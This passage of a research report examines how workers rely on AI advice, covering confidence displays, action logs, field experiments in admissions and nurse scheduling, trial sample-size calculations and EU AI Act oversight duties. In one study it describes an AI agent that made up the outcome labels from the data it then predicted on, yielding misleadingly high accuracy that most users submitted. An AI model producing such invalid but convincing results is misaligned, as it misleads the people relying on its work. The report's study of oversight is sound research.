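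A brief search of research preprints found no such trial of a confidence display or an audit trail in an AI tool in daily company use. The search did not systematically cover trial registries, medical databases or companies' unpublished tests, so one may exist. Researchers have tested explanations on real cases, for example with microloan evaluators, employment counsellors and MIT Solve's screeners. For the other features, the closest tests differ from daily work in important ways:

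| Feature | Closest test | Difference from daily work |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 149 loan specialists judged past applications | No borrower's loan depended on the decision |
| Action log | Groups of 12 technology workers checked an agent's results | Researchers chose the tasks |
| Source links | 26 NASA scientists and engineers edited drafts | Two tasks of about 20 minutes each |
| Reliance record | 450 freelancers sorted photographs | Almog created the job for the experiment |

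*Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) is a registered plan for a trial with 200 loan officers at a commercial bank, half of whom get an AI assistant trained on the bank's lending history. The researchers record each officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the officer's final action, so they could measure how officers treat right and wrong advice. But the trial mainly tests access to the AI. There are two versions of the assistant, each given to 50 officers, and the public registration doesn't explain how they differ. The trial runs until September 2027, and the registration gives no results.

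### What the wider evidence covers

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two working alone. There were losses in tasks where people made decisions and gains in tasks where they created content. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

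This meta-analysis included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. That is easy to do with photographs or puzzles, but few hospitals or lenders would let an AI decide real cases by itself for the sake of a comparison. Because of the dates it covers, the analysis also contains little or nothing about current AI agents.

### Admissions officers and two equally good scores

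*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on real admissions decisions at a highly selective US university. In the 2021–22 cycle, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, which estimated the applicant's chance of admission based on the university's earlier decisions.

The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate, one trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and when they differed, the gap averaged two points. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score to show, so they could compare higher and lower scores without knowingly giving anyone a worse prediction.

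| Model with the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one year | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Trained on two years | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% |

Overall, seeing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect didn't grow with the gap between the scores, and it changed direction from one size of gap to the next.

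Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The officers clearly did not follow the score mechanically, but it could still have mattered to applicants.

The experiment can't show whether officers gave the score little weight or used it but ignored differences of a point or two. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and never admitted or rejected anyone on the score alone. Lee and colleagues take the higher admission rate among high-scoring applicants as a sign that the scores mattered, but the models were trained to predict officers' decisions, so those applicants would have got in more often even if nobody had looked at the scores.

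The experiment varied the value of a score but not whether officers saw one, and admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so it can't measure over-reliance. It still suggests caution about the laboratory results. In the city-photograph experiments, changing a confidence score by ten points affected how much advice people accepted. Those participants had only a photograph and their own impression to compare with the AI's advice, while admissions officers had essays, recommendation letters and years of experience.

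Experiments and records from other public bodies partly fit this picture. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues (2023) in which giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. They also cite De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), who found that child-welfare hotline staff followed an algorithm less often when it displayed a wrong estimate of risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is how appropriate reliance should look, although the wrong estimates were not assigned at random.

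### Ward managers and suggested shift changes

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations and a confidence indicator with 16 staff at a German hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who plan shifts as part of their jobs, and four were nurses. All 16 used a prototype with partly invented data, so no real shift depended on their choices.

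In one task, participants accepted or declined six suggested changes to a shift plan, once with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

| | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted (of 6) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in decisions (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Time spent looking at suggestions | 28 seconds | 42 seconds |
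| Time spent looking at the schedule | 124 seconds | 104 seconds |
| Share of viewing time on the schedule | 73% | 65% |

Explanations did not significantly affect acceptance or confidence, but they significantly reduced the share of viewing time people spent on the schedule. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that people used the explanations as reassurance instead of checking the schedule themselves.

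That reading is plausible, because total viewing time hardly changed and people seem to have spent time on the explanations that they would otherwise have spent on the schedule. But extra text will always attract some attention, and the drop in seconds spent on the schedule was not statistically reliable. The paper also doesn't report which suggestions were good, so people may have checked less and accepted more bad suggestions, or they may have found what they needed faster. With 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in acceptance.

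The other task tested whether staff could read a display of uncertainty. The prototype predicted how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. In one version, a shaded band around each line showed the range of likely values, so a wider band meant a less certain forecast. Participants had trouble reading the band, even though the screen offered a note explaining it. On average, they found 94% of the days that required a change to the plan, but only 44% of the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts. Many looked for the highest point of the band instead of the widest.

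The bands also lowered people's confidence in their decisions, from 5.00 to 3.94 on the seven-point scale. Lower confidence could be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but not if people have misread the display. Some participants also didn't know how to use the information. One who did said they would plan reserve staff if uncertainty about absences was high.

Rollwagen and colleagues also cite a scheduling system with explanations that Shia and colleagues (2026) introduced for 156 nurses. Scheduling took less time and produced fewer errors afterwards. But Shia and colleagues compared results before and after introducing the whole system, so their study can't show what the explanations contributed.

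### Why laboratory effects may change at work

AI errors are usually much rarer at work than in laboratory experiments. In several experiments the AI was wrong half the time, which gave people good reason to check it. Suppose a worker needs five minutes to check an output and catches 60% of the errors in the outputs she checks. If half the outputs are wrong, she spends about 17 minutes for each error she catches. If 5% are wrong, she spends about 167 minutes. She may sensibly check less than participants in those experiments did.

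A good confidence indicator could be more valuable in this situation. If half of all errors fall among the 10% of outputs that the AI marks as uncertain, a quarter of those are wrong. Checking only the marked outputs would take the worker about 33 minutes per error caught. This works only if she keeps taking the marks seriously even though three out of four marked outputs are correct.

Workers also learn about their mistakes late or never, so they have less chance to correct for a misleading score than participants in the coloured-dots experiment, who saw the right answer after every trial.

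Workload could change reliance in either direction. Le and Kunz found that people were more likely to confirm faulty AI output under a heavy workload, while most Zara managers departed from price recommendations more often when they had too many to check. Short experiments can also create time pressure that a real task lacks. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent on a data-science assignment from a software company's real hiring process. They had 30 minutes, whereas job applicants had several days.

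The task was to predict which employees would leave, using data that didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up who had left from the same data it then used for its predictions, so its high accuracy didn't show that it could predict departures. Eleven of the 20 submitted analyses had this flaw. People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid analysis. If they had been given several days, some might have noticed the flaw, while others might have spent the extra time refining a flawed analysis.

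Behaviour may also change over months of use. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) in which a new risk score at first affected the sentences Virginia judges gave, but the judges used it less over time. A trial of only a few weeks would have overstated the score's lasting influence. In the nurse-scheduling study, by contrast, one participant felt more confident on the third use of the prototype. A display that confuses people in their first session may become useful later, or they may stop noticing it.

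Employees also have careers to protect. The freelancers in Almog's study gave up accuracy to look less dependent on AI to a stranger, for the chance of a $20 job. An employee whose manager decides on her promotion has more at stake, but she may also have years to show her skill.

### How large a proper trial would have to be

The key measure in a trial would be how often staff accept wrong advice. Suppose they accept 40% of it without a new display, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 30%. By the usual standards, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (its *power*) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of wrong-advice cases needed in each group is then:

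- [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70)]² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 356

Here 0.35 is the average of the two acceptance rates, 0.10 is the difference between them, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% error rate and 80% power. Because only wrong advice counts, the total number of cases depends on how often the AI errs:

| Share of AI advice that is wrong | Cases needed per group |
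|---|---|
| 50% | 712 |
| 20% | 1,780 |
| 5% | 7,120 |
| 1% | 35,600 |

To observe the same number of AI errors, an experimenter who makes the AI wrong half the time needs a tenth as many cases as a company whose AI is wrong 5% of the time. This saves a lot of money, but the unusually high error rates make laboratory results hard to apply to workplaces.

These totals treat every decision as independent. In practice, some workers accept almost everything and others check almost everything, so 20 decisions by one person tell researchers less than single decisions by 20 people. The standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of wrong-advice cases per worker and ρ measures how alike one worker's decisions are. If ρ is 0.05 and the AI errs in 5% of cases, each group needs:

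| Wrong-advice cases per worker | All cases per worker | Workers | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 86 | 8,600 |
| 20 | 400 | 35 | 14,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 22 | 44,000 |

A longer trial can't fully make up for a small staff. Under these assumptions, each group needs at least 18 workers, however many cases they handle. In the middle row, two groups of 35 people would judge 28,000 cases in total, which would take eight weeks at ten cases per person per day.

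Finding out which advice was wrong could take more work than running the trial. If an expert needs ten minutes per case to establish the right answer, 28,000 cases would take about 4,700 hours, or two to three years of full-time work. Even then, the right answer for refused loans would remain unknown.

The method from the admissions experiment could reduce the number of cases experts have to check. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they are equally accurate and the company shows one at random, staff will see wrong advice in about half of the disagreements. Before correcting for repeated decisions, experts would have to check about 712 cases per group instead of 7,120. But the trial would miss errors that both models make, and staff might have to process more cases in total to get enough disagreements.

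The bank trial is large but may yield few cases of wrong advice. Its 200 officers are due to handle 5,000 applications, so each version of the assistant would cover about 1,250. If the assistant is wrong on 5% of them, each version would have about 62 wrong-advice cases. Even without the correction for repeated decisions, Su could reliably detect a difference between versions only if it were at least as large as a fall from 40% to about 17%.

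### Logs and automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many tools for hiring, university admissions and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Those people must be able to "remain aware" that they may rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

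The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Providers must also keep the logs they control, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

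| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to that month's update of the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

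A weaker duty on training applies now. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the amended law doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level.

The duty on automation bias rests on the assumption that people who are aware of the tendency can resist it, but experiments give this limited support. In the city-photograph experiments, the warning made people accept less wrong advice but also less right advice. In the flight simulator, students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it could err. A provider could meet the duty with a warning that has the same mixed effect, because the wording covers what overseers are able to be aware of, not how much wrong advice they reject.

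The logging duty helps investigators after something has gone wrong, even if it never changes a worker's behaviour. But a log can improve the original decision only if a worker reads it in time and finds the error. Many participants in the agent experiments failed to do this even with the log in front of them. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short to learn from past decisions. If a loan defaults after a year, a lender that deleted its logs at six months could not look up what the AI had advised.

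Companies could collect much of the data for the missing trial by storing logs with each worker's final decision and the outcome. A company that has to add warnings or logs by December 2027 could introduce them a few months early for a randomly chosen half of its staff, then compare how much wrong advice each half accepts.
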